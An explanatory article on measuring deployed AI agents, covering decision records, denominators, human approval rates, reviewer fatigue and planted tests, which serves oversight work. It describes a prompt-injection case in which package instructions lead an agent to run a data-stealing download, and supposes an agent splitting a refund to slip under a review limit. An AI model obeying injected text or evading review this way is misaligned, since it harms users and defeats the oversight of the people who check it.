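# Performance metrics for deployed AI agents: decision volume, human approval rate and error rate

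## Agent fleets, their decisions and the people who review them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as issuing a refund, changing a file or sending a message, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces text. Organisations run agents in fields such as customer service, insurance and software maintenance, and use three aggregate figures to judge how well they work. Decision volume is the number of decisions the agents make in a stated period. The approval rate is the share of decisions put to a human reviewer that the reviewer approves. The error rate is the share of the agents' decisions that are wrong by a stated standard, counted before any human review.

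The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents by their use of tools, partly because researchers can learn what a system does in the world by observing which tools it uses. Other definitions stress autonomy, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes as the ability to operate without human intervention or guidance. Most agents are not fully autonomous in that sense, so their performance figures depend heavily on the people around them.

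A fleet is all the agents that one organisation runs. It often includes several versions at once. For example, a company that tries a new model on a tenth of its customers runs two versions until the trial ends.

### What counts as a decision

A hypothetical retailer's fleet makes 10,000 decisions a day, 8,000 on refunds and 2,000 on damage claims. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, an agent looks up the order, opens the customer's photograph, checks the courier's delivery record, reads the returns policy and sends the payment. Each use of a tool is a tool call, so the agent makes five tool calls but only one decision, to accept the claim. A decision is a choice that has a consequence and that someone can judge right or wrong; looking up an order is only a step towards one. The task is settling the customer's whole complaint, which may take more than one decision, for instance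 if the customer also wants the delivery fee back.

The same day's work looks different depending on the unit counted. If a damage claim takes five tool calls and a refund takes two, damage claims make up 20% of the retailer's decisions but 38% of its tool calls. Anthropic had a similar problem with its public API, the interface through which other companies' software reaches its models. It could not reliably link separate requests into sessions, so it counted individual tool calls. Anthropic acknowledges that this method gives extra weight to deployments that work through many small actions, such as repeated file edits. For Claude Code, its own coding agent, it could count whole sessions and also turns. A turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops.

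Whole tasks are also an awkward unit, because one task can contain both right and wrong decisions. For example, the agent might rightly accept the claim for the kettle but wrongly refuse the delivery fee. Each decision can be clearly marked right or wrong, so the retailer logs every decision separately, in a decision record.

### Approving, interrupting and auditing

Each day, 1,000 of the agents' 10,000 decisions wait for the retailer's staff to review them: 400 refunds above a set amount and 600 of the larger damage claims. The agents carry out the other 9,000 without review.

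With approval before the action, the agent proposes a step and takes it only if a person agrees. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes a common variant in which the agent works alone until a risk signal stops it, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. The retailer's money limit is one such signal. This kind of review yields the approval rate, the number of rejections and the time each reviewer took. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that asking only after an irreversible action is notification rather than control. A click on "approve" for a refund that the customer has already received should not count toward the approval rate.

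With interruption, the agent proceeds by default, and a person who is watching can pause it, redirect it or take over. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that operate ordinary software, treats this as a safeguard in its own right, needed because conditions can change faster than a person can correct the agent. The interruption rate is the share of turns or decisions in which someone stepped in. It is hard to interpret on its own, since an uninterrupted decision may have been correct or may have had no one watching it. Interruption also suits slow work better than fast work. The retailer's fleet makes 10,000 decisions a day, about one every nine seconds around the clock, which is too fast for anyone to follow live.

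The error rate comes from audits, in which a reviewer carefully checks decisions after they are finished. Because the error rate measures the agents' mistakes before any human review, the auditors have to draw from all 10,000 decisions, including proposals that staff rejected and that never took effect. An audit cannot stop a bad refund, though it may lead to a correction. Decision volume can be counted from a complete log without a supervisor.

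People move between these forms of supervision as they gain experience. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, but Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so some of the shift may only be users changing a setting. Nearly all of the work was also programming, where users can quickly check code by running it, a test that has no equivalent for a refund.

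*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that human approval of every action becomes impossible as agents take on longer and more complex work. It recommends matching the form of oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements where data on the agents' performance justify it. Under this approach, a fleet's performance metrics help determine how much of its work people see.

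### Rates, samples and intervals

Much confusion about agent metrics comes from the choice of denominator. Suppose the retailer's staff approve 940 of the 1,000 decisions they review, an approval rate of 94%. A badly designed dashboard could divide the same 940 by all 10,000 decisions and show 9.4%, or count the 9,000 unreviewed decisions as approved and show 99.4%. Only the 94% figure measures how often staff approved the decisions they reviewed. It does not describe the other 9,000, which are mostly smaller and simpler.

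Carefully checking all 10,000 decisions would take more people than the agents save, so auditors check a random sample, in which every decision has the same chance of selection. This lets them generalise from the sample to all the decisions. A sample of decisions that customers complained about would contain far too many mistakes, and a sample of cases that went to staff would contain too many expensive cases.

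Suppose auditors draw 400 of a day's 10,000 decisions at random and find that 12, or 3%, are wrong. That suggests about 300 wrong decisions across the day, but another sample of 400 might have contained 8 errors, or 17. A confidence interval expresses this sampling uncertainty as a range. Here the 95% interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%, or from 170 to 520 wrong decisions. If the auditors repeated the exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. A sample four times as large gives an interval about half as wide.

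A larger sample does not correct a biased measurement, however. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, enough to estimate each industry's share to within half a percentage point. From the same traffic, it estimated that 73% of tool calls had a human in the loop in some way. But Claude classified the calls, and when the researchers checked its work by hand, they found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

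### What teams with deployed agents report

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses interviews and a survey of people who build agents to examine how common human supervision is outside a single company's products. The researchers interviewed 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each; 14 had systems in full production and 6 were in final pilots. The online survey ran from July to October 2025 and had 47 optional questions.

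*Measuring Agents in Production* gives a sample of 306 practitioners in its listing for ICLR 2026 and 86 in its version for ICML 2026, both machine-learning conferences. The survey drew 306 valid responses, including some from people working on prototypes, research projects and retired systems, and 86 respondents said their system was in production or in a pilot. The headline percentages are the same in both versions because they come from the smaller group. Many respondents skipped questions, so the actual denominators for these percentages are smaller than 86.

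Sixty people answered a question about how many steps their agents take before needing human input. In 68% of their systems, the agent could take at most ten steps before it required input from its user, and in 47% at most four. Prototypes and research systems ran longer. The interviews suggest that teams set these limits deliberately to make their agents more reliable, and 16 of the 20 teams had their agents follow a workflow laid out in advance. These figures don't show what share of decisions a person approves, because the number of steps per decision varies. Ten steps might cover three refunds or half of one difficult damage claim.

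In the survey, 23 of the 31 respondents who answered the question on evaluation (74%) ticked a manual method when asked to select every method that gave them confidence in their system's output. The abstracts report that 74% of teams "depend primarily on human evaluation", but the answers don't show whether respondents relied on it primarily. The manual methods included expert review and red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weak points, so the figure mixes checks on live work with tests that may come before release. About half (52%) used a judge model, a language model that marks outputs as right or wrong.

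With only 31 answers, the 95% confidence interval around the 74% runs from roughly 57% to 86%, and that range assumes a random sample. Pan and colleagues instead recruited through agent-builders' events and social networks, and they acknowledge that their sample is skewed towards successful deployments. Their results support the view that human checking was common among such teams in late 2025, but do not establish how common it was across industry, and practice may have changed since.

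The interviews are in some ways more useful than the percentages. In the simplest form of approval, one team's agents diagnose problems and propose changes, and engineers carry them out. Another team, which automates insurance claims, has a judge model score its confidence in each response. Experts receive the low-scoring cases, and the team also checks a random share of the high-scoring ones, which is its only way of knowing how often the judge model is confidently wrong. Every interviewed team that used a judge model also kept human reviewers.

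### Why tests before release do not replace the counts

Many teams lack a large set of cases with known answers, which would in principle let them measure their agent's error rate once and rely on that figure afterwards. In 15 of the 20 interviews, Pan and colleagues found no such benchmark, only user feedback, production monitoring and comparisons between live versions. In insurance, the right answer may become clear only later, through a financial loss or a delay to a patient's approval.

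Even a good test set reflects conditions only as they were when someone compiled it. After Christmas, for example, many of the retailer's customers return gifts and have no order number. The courier may also change the format of its delivery records, and an agent that read the old format correctly can misread the new one. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its announcement of *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues, that monitoring after deployment is crucial because AI systems vary in ways that are hard to predict.

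Reviewers also change, which no test of the agent alone can capture. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) cites research in which the effectiveness of human approval varies with workload, interface design, familiarity and time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities people need to do it.

Use of an agent can shift without a matching change in the model, as it did with Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, its longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic observed that the rise was smooth across several model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each launch. It suspects that growing trust and more ambitious tasks played a part. From mid-January, the longest turns shortened somewhat. The number of users had doubled by mid-February,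 and people returning from their holidays may have brought more tightly defined work.

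## Recording decisions and counting them

A customer of the hypothetical retailer returns a coffee machine. An agent looks up the order and proposes a refund of £180. The retailer's agents may refund at most £100 without review, so a member of staff checks the proposal and approves it, and the agent sends the payment. Three days later an auditor notices that the customer used a discount code and paid only £150. To count this case correctly, as one decision that was approved but wrong, the retailer has to log each of these events and connect them.

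### How a decision record takes shape

When the agent chooses an outcome, the logging software gives the decision a unique identifier and records its type, the time, the agent version, the inputs and the proposed outcome. It later adds the reviewer's verdict and the auditor's correction as separate entries under the same identifier.

| Field | Proposal | Review | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision identifier | D-48213 | D-48213 | D-48213 |
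| Decision type | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 14:02:11, UTC+1 | 14 September 2026, 14:19:40, UTC+1 | 17 September 2026, 10:30:05, UTC+1 |
| Agent version or person | Refunds agent, version 4.2 | Reviewer 17 | Auditor 3 |
| Inputs | Order 77120: list price £180, item back on 12 September | The proposal and the order | The order and the receipt, with a £30 discount |
| Outcome | Refund £180 | Approve £180 without changes | Wrong: £150 was due |

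The time includes the offset from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) because local times can be ambiguous. When British clocks go back in October, the hour from 1am to 2am happens twice, and without the offset the decisions from both hours would be counted together.

The inputs should show what the agent saw at the time. If the entry held only an order number, an auditor would have to look up the order, which someone may have amended since. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) treats a record as adequate only if it can be used to reconstruct the decision's context as well as the decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for developers to log more, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its choice. For the coffee machine, those details might show whether the agent ignored the discount or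 never saw it.

Staff sometimes change a proposal rather than accept or reject it. If the reviewer had cut the refund to £150, the log should still show the agent's original £180. Otherwise, the error rate would miss the agent's mistake. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) proposes such records for AI-generated metadata, with an entry for every human edit and a required reviewer name and reason. For the 9,000 decisions a day that staff do not review, the log needs an explicit "not reviewed" entry so that dashboards don't count them as approved.

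An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* proposes enforcing this through database permissions. Software can also detect altered records using hashes, short codes computed from a record's contents that change if the contents change. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) describes a format in which each record includes the previous record's hash, so altering an old record breaks the chain. The chain cannot be used to detect decisions that the software never logged.

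Much of this work is still at the design stage. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* says a real deployment would need an append-only log, and *Decision Trace Schema* found only one open-source format in use at production scale that has an explicit structure for policy decisions. That format comes from Open Policy Agent, software that checks requests against an organisation's rules. The format could show that the rules allowed a refund of £180, but not that the customer had paid only £150.

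### Choosing a unit

The retailer's 10,000 decisions a day involve 26,000 tool calls, two for each of the 8,000 refunds and five for each of the 2,000 damage claims. Suppose these decisions settle 8,000 tasks, since some complaints need two decisions, over 12,000 sessions. A session here is one continuous conversation, and there are more sessions than tasks because many customers leave to find a receipt or take a photograph and come back later. Suppose also that 300 decisions are wrong, each caused by one faulty tool call, and that no task or session contains more than one wrong decision.

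| Unit | Daily volume | Units with a mistake | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 26,000 | 300 | 1.2% |
| Session | 12,000 | 300 | 2.5% |
| Decision | 10,000 | 300 | 3.0% |
| Task | 8,000 | 300 | 3.8% |

The same 300 mistakes produce an error rate three times as high per task as per tool call. Tool calls are an especially poor denominator for comparing agents. If two versions of an agent both get 30 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, but one needs two tool calls per decision and the other needs five, their error rates per tool call are 1.5% and 0.6%. The second looks better only because it takes more steps. Tool calls are still the right unit for measuring technical faults and running costs, and tasks are closer to what the customer experiences.

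Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude classify each one based on the call's context, including the instructions and conversation up to that point. It then grouped similar calls into clusters. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls. Deployments that make many calls in sequence carry extra weight in such a sample, so this figure is a share of agents' activity and may differ a lot from software engineering's share of deployments or tasks.

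The distortion can be large. Suppose a software company's agents complete 100 tasks of 50 calls each, and a booking service's agents complete 1,000 tasks of 5 calls each. Both make 5,000 calls, so each would supply about half of a random sample of calls, although the software company's agents completed only about 9% of the tasks.

An organisation that can link its calls to decisions can correct for this by weighting each call by one divided by the number of calls in its decision. In the retailer's log, 16,000 refund calls weighted by 1/2 give 8,000, and 10,000 damage-claim calls weighted by 1/5 give 2,000, the true numbers of decisions. Anthropic could not do this with its API sample because it could not link the calls.

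In another study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Counting sessions also introduces a bias, because people who use the tool often contribute more of them. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code data with productivity measures from GitHub. It starts with turns but merges them into sessions to study supervision, because the productivity measures fit sessions better. A session is too imprecise a unit for the retailer, since it may contain two decisions or none.

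### What belongs in the denominator

A retry is a new tool call but not a new decision, as when an agent resends a refund because the payment system didn't respond. If each payment request includes the decision's identifier, the payment system can reject the second request if the first went through. If the agent reconsiders a refused claim because the customer sent a better photograph, that is a new decision, with its own identifier and a link to the old one.

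Logging software may also resend an entry when it gets no confirmation that the first copy arrived. The copies share an identifier, so the retailer can count them once. If a customer asks for the same refund by chat and by email, however, two agents may each decide to pay it. Both decisions count, because the second payment is a real mistake.

The number of rows in a log can therefore differ from the number of decisions. The coffee-machine refund took three rows. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a collection of design patterns for agents, describes an audit trail that writes one entry before an action and another after it, so counting rows would roughly double the volume. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proposes a system in which a supervising agent accepts or declines other agents' proposals, and each of its decisions produces exactly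 one entry. Counting rows in that system gives the number of decisions, including declined proposals, which the retailer also needs for its error rate.

If a customer closes the chat before the agent reaches an outcome, the task produces no decision and stays out of the error rate's denominator, but the retailer should count it separately. Suppose a new version stalls on 500 of the hardest damage claims each day until the customers give up, and the old version would have got 100 of them wrong. The error rate falls from 3% (300 of 10,000) to 2.1% (200 of 9,500), while 500 customers get no answer. Cases that an agent hands to staff without proposing anything need a separate count for the same reason.

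Test cases need a label so that they can be excluded from the decision volume. After a software change, the retailer's engineers may run hundreds of invented orders through the fleet, and without a label these look like real work. Anthropic could not separate live use from tests in its API traffic. Several of the clusters that Claude rated riskiest appeared to be security evaluations, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered ever took place.

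Subagents, which take on part of another agent's work, make it easy to count the same decision twice. For damage claims, a subagent might report whether the damage in a photograph looks genuine, while the main agent decides the claim. The report is an input to that one decision. If the retailer counted the 2,000 daily reports as decisions, its daily volume would rise to 12,000. If all the reports were correct, the error rate would fall from 3% to 2.5%, even though customers got no better answers. Decisions do count when a subagent makes them itself, as it does if it can send payments.

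Auditors still need to trace a wrong claim back to a misread photograph. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore gives each record identifiers for the original request and for the parent agent's record. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes combining the records of collaborating agents into one larger record. When agents from several organisations work together, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping their records consistent.

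### What current tools record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data. Its conventions for generative AI represent an agent's work as a tree of spans, each a timed record of one operation. In the example from OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the top span is named "invoke_agent", and below it are a "chat" span for each model call and an "execute_tool" span for each tool use. The coffee-machine refund would produce two "execute_tool" spans. The retailer has to add its own decision identifiers, because none of these spans is a decision record and one invocation may lead to several decisions or none.

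By default, the spans also omit prompts and tool arguments, which can contain sensitive data. The retailer would see that the agent called the payment tool, but not that it sent £180.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for an agent's name and version, but requires them only when they are available. It marks both as "Development", meaning they may still change. A trace can therefore follow the conventions without showing which version of an agent made a decision, and each application chooses what a version number covers. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved all its generative-AI conventions to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that on 21 August they still had Development status and no official release.

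The list of transferred fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* includes a label for an evaluator's verdict, such as "correct" or "incorrect", but no field for a human reviewer's approval or rejection. Wang stresses that OpenTelemetry only carries this verdict, which a rule, a judge model or some other system has to supply. He also warns that a gateway, the software a company routes its model calls through, misses any planning and tool use inside the agent's own program.

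Changes to a format can distort the counts. Version 1.37 of the conventions replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", according to a history by the database company Greptime (2026). A dashboard that grouped calls by the old name would show a drop to zero once the agents' software adopted the new one, even if the agents were working normally. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* avoids this problem by adding fields to its core format but never removing any, and *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* includes the format version in each event.

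Amazon Connect, a contact-centre service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, provides ready-made counts. AWS's *AI agent metrics* treats each combination of name and version as a separate agent, so a retailer that tries a new version alongside the old one has two active agents. The service counts agent invocations, tool invocations and customer contacts separately. In its invocation success rate, "success" means only that the invocation ran without a technical failure such as an API error or a timeout, so the £180 refund would count as a success.

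AWS also offers measures of quality, but with different denominators. For the goal success rate, a language model marks each whole session as successful or unsuccessful, while for tool selection accuracy a model marks each tool call. An agent could score 0.95 on tool selection and 0.70 on goals, since one bad call can make a session of ten calls fail. Oracle's *Monitor and Evaluate AI Agents* defines the error rate as the percentage of user sessions that ended in an error. Comparing that rate with the retailer's 3% would mean comparing sessions with decisions, and probably software failures with wrong refunds.

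### What volume reveals by itself

Decision volume can reveal a fault before anyone has judged a decision. The retailer's agents normally make 2.6 tool calls per decision. If that ratio climbs to 5 one morning while the number of decisions holds steady, agents are probably repeating calls in a loop, perhaps because a tool keeps failing. *The KPIs that actually matter for production AI agents* (Fateh and Liu, 2026) describes agents that cycle through reasoning steps without acting. Tool calls may not rise in that case, so the signs to look for are slower and fewer decisions.

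An outage shows up as a drop in recorded decisions. The fleet makes about 417 decisions in an average hour, 333 on refunds and 83 on damage claims. If the photograph tool breaks and damage claims stop, the total falls by only 20%, which could be mistaken for a quiet hour. But the count for damage claims falls to zero, so the retailer should watch each type separately. It should also compare its log with the payment system's records. If payments continue while decision records stop, the agents are working and the logging has failed.

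A sudden rise in volume often means a new source of work. If the retailer adds a refund button to its app, volume might jump from 10,000 to 13,000 overnight, and recording the source of each request would show where the increase came from. The new requests may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the overall error rate can change even if the agents handle each type of decision as well as before.

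Volume can also show when decisions move out of human review. Suppose a manager raises the limit for unreviewed refunds from £100 to £150, and the number of refunds that staff review falls from 400 to 250. Total volume stays the same and the approval rate may barely change, but the reviewed share of all decisions drops from 10% to 8.5%. An agent that split a £180 refund into two payments of £90 would also avoid review and add a decision to the volume, which staff could detect by counting refunds per order.

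None of these counts measures whether the decisions are right. Fateh and Liu begin with an agent that handled 10,000 tasks in a month and ask how many it got right. Mistakes can also increase volume. If agents wrongly refuse 200 claims and every customer applies again, the fleet makes 200 extra decisions. Cost per decision also ignores whether decisions are right, so Fateh and Liu recommend cost per successful task. An agent that costs $0.10 a run and fails half the time costs $0.20 per success.

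Volume determines how many mistakes a given error rate produces. If the fleet's volume grows from 10,000 to 20,000 decisions a day and the error rate falls from 3% to 2%, the agents are more accurate, but their wrong decisions rise from 300 to 400 a day.

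## What the human approval rate measures

The retailer's staff approve 940 of the 1,000 decisions they review each day, a rate of 94%. This rate depends on both the quality of the agents' proposals and how carefully staff check them, so it can rise because the agents have improved or because reviewers have become less careful.

### Which decisions count as approved

Suppose that on a typical day staff approve 910 proposals unchanged, approve 30 after rewording the message to the customer, change the amount in 25, and reject 35. Rewording a message leaves the agent's decision intact, so those 30 count as approvals. Changing the amount replaces the agent's decision with the reviewer's, so those 25 count as rejections, even if the software records them as "approved with edits". A dashboard that counted every edited proposal as approved would show an approval rate of 96.5% instead of 94%.

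Some proposals time out because no one opens them before a deadline. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 expire on a busy day and staff approve 893 of the other 950. The approval rate among reviewed proposals is still 94%. Dividing by all 1,000 gives 89.3%, which makes the agents look worse when the problem is a shortage of reviewers. Timeouts should therefore be counted separately. If the software pays the refund when the deadline passes, the timeout is an automatic approval.

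Decisions approved automatically under a rule or setting are left out of the approval rate because no one judges them, as with the retailer's 9,000 unreviewed decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an idea of how common they can be. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

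Automatic approval also changes which decisions people review. Suppose the retailer stops reviewing its 500 simplest cases, of which staff used to approve 495. Staff still approve 445 of the other 500, so the approval rate drops from 94% to 89%, although neither the agents nor the staff have changed.

### From approvals to escaped errors

Let p be the error rate among the reviewed decisions. The catch rate, s, is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers reject, and the false rejection rate, f, is the share of correct decisions that they reject. Correct decisions make up 1 − p of the total, and reviewers approve 1 − f of them. Wrong decisions make up p of the total, and reviewers approve 1 − s of those. Adding the two kinds of approval gives the approval rate, A:

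A = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − s)

The escaped error rate is the share of approved decisions that are wrong. It equals the wrong approvals divided by all approvals:

Escaped error rate = p(1 − s) / A

Anthropic reports a 97% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, but the same rate could occur in very different situations. The 13.6% catch rate below comes from an Anthropic experiment.

| Situation | Error rate (p) | Catch rate (s) | False rejection rate (f) | Wrong approvals per 1,000 reviewed | Escaped error rate |
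|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checking | 3% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Weak checking, few mistakes | 1% | 13.6% | 2.9% | 9 | 0.9% |
| Weak checking, many mistakes | 22% | 13.6% | 0% | 190 | About 20% |

Reviewers reject 30 decisions per 1,000 in every row. With perfect checking, all 30 are mistakes, and the agent made no others. With weak checking and few mistakes, about 29 of the 30 rejected decisions are correct. With weak checking and many mistakes, all 30 are wrong, but so are 190 of the decisions that reviewers approved. An organisation that knows only its approval rate can't tell which of these situations it is in.

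If it also knows s and f, it can solve the equation for the error rate:

p = (1 − A − f) / (s − f)

The result is unreliable when reviewers catch few mistakes. With A at 97% and s at 13.6%, a false rejection rate of 2.9% implies that about 1% of decisions are wrong, while a false rejection rate of 2% implies about 9%. If s and f are equal, reviewers reject right and wrong decisions at the same rate, so the approval rate does not depend on how often the agents are wrong.

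The approval rate can also rise as results get worse. Suppose 50 of the retailer's 1,000 reviewed decisions are wrong, and staff catch 40 of them but also reject 20 correct ones. The approval rate is 94%, and 10 mistakes get through, or 1.1% of approvals. If tired staff catch only 20 of the 50 and still reject 20 correct decisions, the approval rate rises to 96%, but 30 mistakes get through.

### What 1,053 testers approved

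Anthropic published its approval data in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude Code plans. In auto mode, a classifier model, rather than the user, checks whether each tool call is safe. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex.

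The contrast does show that users are willing to refuse some requests. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. Anthropic also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier approval rate of 93%. The rise to 97% could reflect better commands, less attention from users or a different set of prompts.

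To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. This is a planted test, a decision known to be wrong that an organisation puts among real ones to see whether reviewers catch it.

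The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6% (95% confidence interval roughly 12% to 16%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so adding their review to the classifier's would have helped very little. The false rejection rate can't be calculated from this experiment because every planted command was dangerous, which means a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

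Anthropic was using the study to support a change to its own product, so an outside replication would be useful. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so a bad command would not have harmed them, and paid testers may want to finish quickly. Developers protecting their own files would probably catch more dangerous commands, but even at three times the testers' catch rate, they would miss 59%.

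Other features of the study may have made the catch rate too high. People tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and the planted commands were obviously dangerous. A £180 refund where £150 was due is much harder to notice. The study covers one kind of danger in one kind of work, so the retailer can't assume that its own catch rate is 13.6%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because flagged sessions aren't typical, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

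In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. He points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. His main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, the instructions for a software package might tell the agent to download model files before running its tests, using a second package that also steals data. That command looks routine, so a catch rate measured on clearly dangerous commands gives little indication of how often a person or a classifier would stop it. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

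### Fatigue, automation bias and rare mistakes

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start, unless the dangerous command appeared at a random point.

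Airport screeners tire quickly too. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA, describes a study in which screeners' detection of prohibited items under high workload dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then declined at an increasing rate. Airports rotate screeners between positions to limit this decline, and the retailer could similarly limit how long anyone reviews refunds without a break.

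Fatigue can't explain most of the missed dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, because testers approved about 83% of them even early in a session. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly, can affect a reviewer from the first prompt. A reviewer may also have learned from experience that almost every prompt is harmless.

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005, *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*). *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Trained professionals have the same difficulty. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers added known cancer cases to the routine work of a practice with 14 radiologists,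 which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed more cancers during this routine work than in a laboratory test where cancers were common. None reported recognising an added case.

If the same effect applies to reviewers of agents, better agents will make their reviewers less effective. Suppose the error rate among the retailer's reviewed decisions falls from 5% to 1%, and the catch rate falls from 80% to 50% because staff stop expecting mistakes. Escaped errors still fall from 10 per 1,000 reviewed decisions to 5, but they would have fallen to 2 if the catch rate had stayed at 80%. The effect may be smaller or larger for the retailer, because checking a refund against a receipt is different from searching an image.

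Rarity also makes people raise fewer false alarms and decide faster that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. In the formula, s and f both fall, and each drop raises the approval rate. Reviewers who are used to good proposals are therefore likely to have a high approval rate, whether or not they would notice a bad one.

Some of these misses are easy to prevent. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many such misses to hasty responses, which people correct when given the chance. The retailer could hold each approved payment for a minute and give the reviewer an undo button.

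### Running planted tests

Airports have used planted tests for more than two decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing threat image projection, which adds fictional guns and other threats to the X-ray images that screeners see and records their responses. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, reports that these tests usually appear in 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether the image was a test.

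The retailer could run similar tests in its review queue. An auditor invents an order and writes a flawed proposal for it, preferably based on a real mistake, such as a refund that ignores a discount code. The proposal looks ordinary to the reviewer, but its log entry has a hidden test label, and the payment system blocks the payment even if the reviewer approves it. No customer is left waiting, because the order is invented. After the reviewer decides, the screen reveals the test and explains the mistake. The retailer leaves the test out of its figures, as it does with any other test case.

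Staff should know that planted tests happen, as the screeners did at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, but they shouldn't be able to recognise one. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which screeners considered about a third of projected images unrealistic. An invented customer with an odd name or an order number in the wrong format would likewise give away a refund test.

The number of tests needed depends on what the retailer wants to know. If staff as a group catch 80 of 100 planted mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 71% to 87%. If they catch 320 of 400, it narrows to about 76% to 84%. At 20 tests a day, 100 tests would take five days and 400 would take 20.

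Comparing individual reviewers takes much longer. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 when the score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, which took an average of 214 tests. Reaching 0.9 took an average of 481. If each of the retailer's reviewers sees one test a day, reaching 214 tests would take most of a working year.

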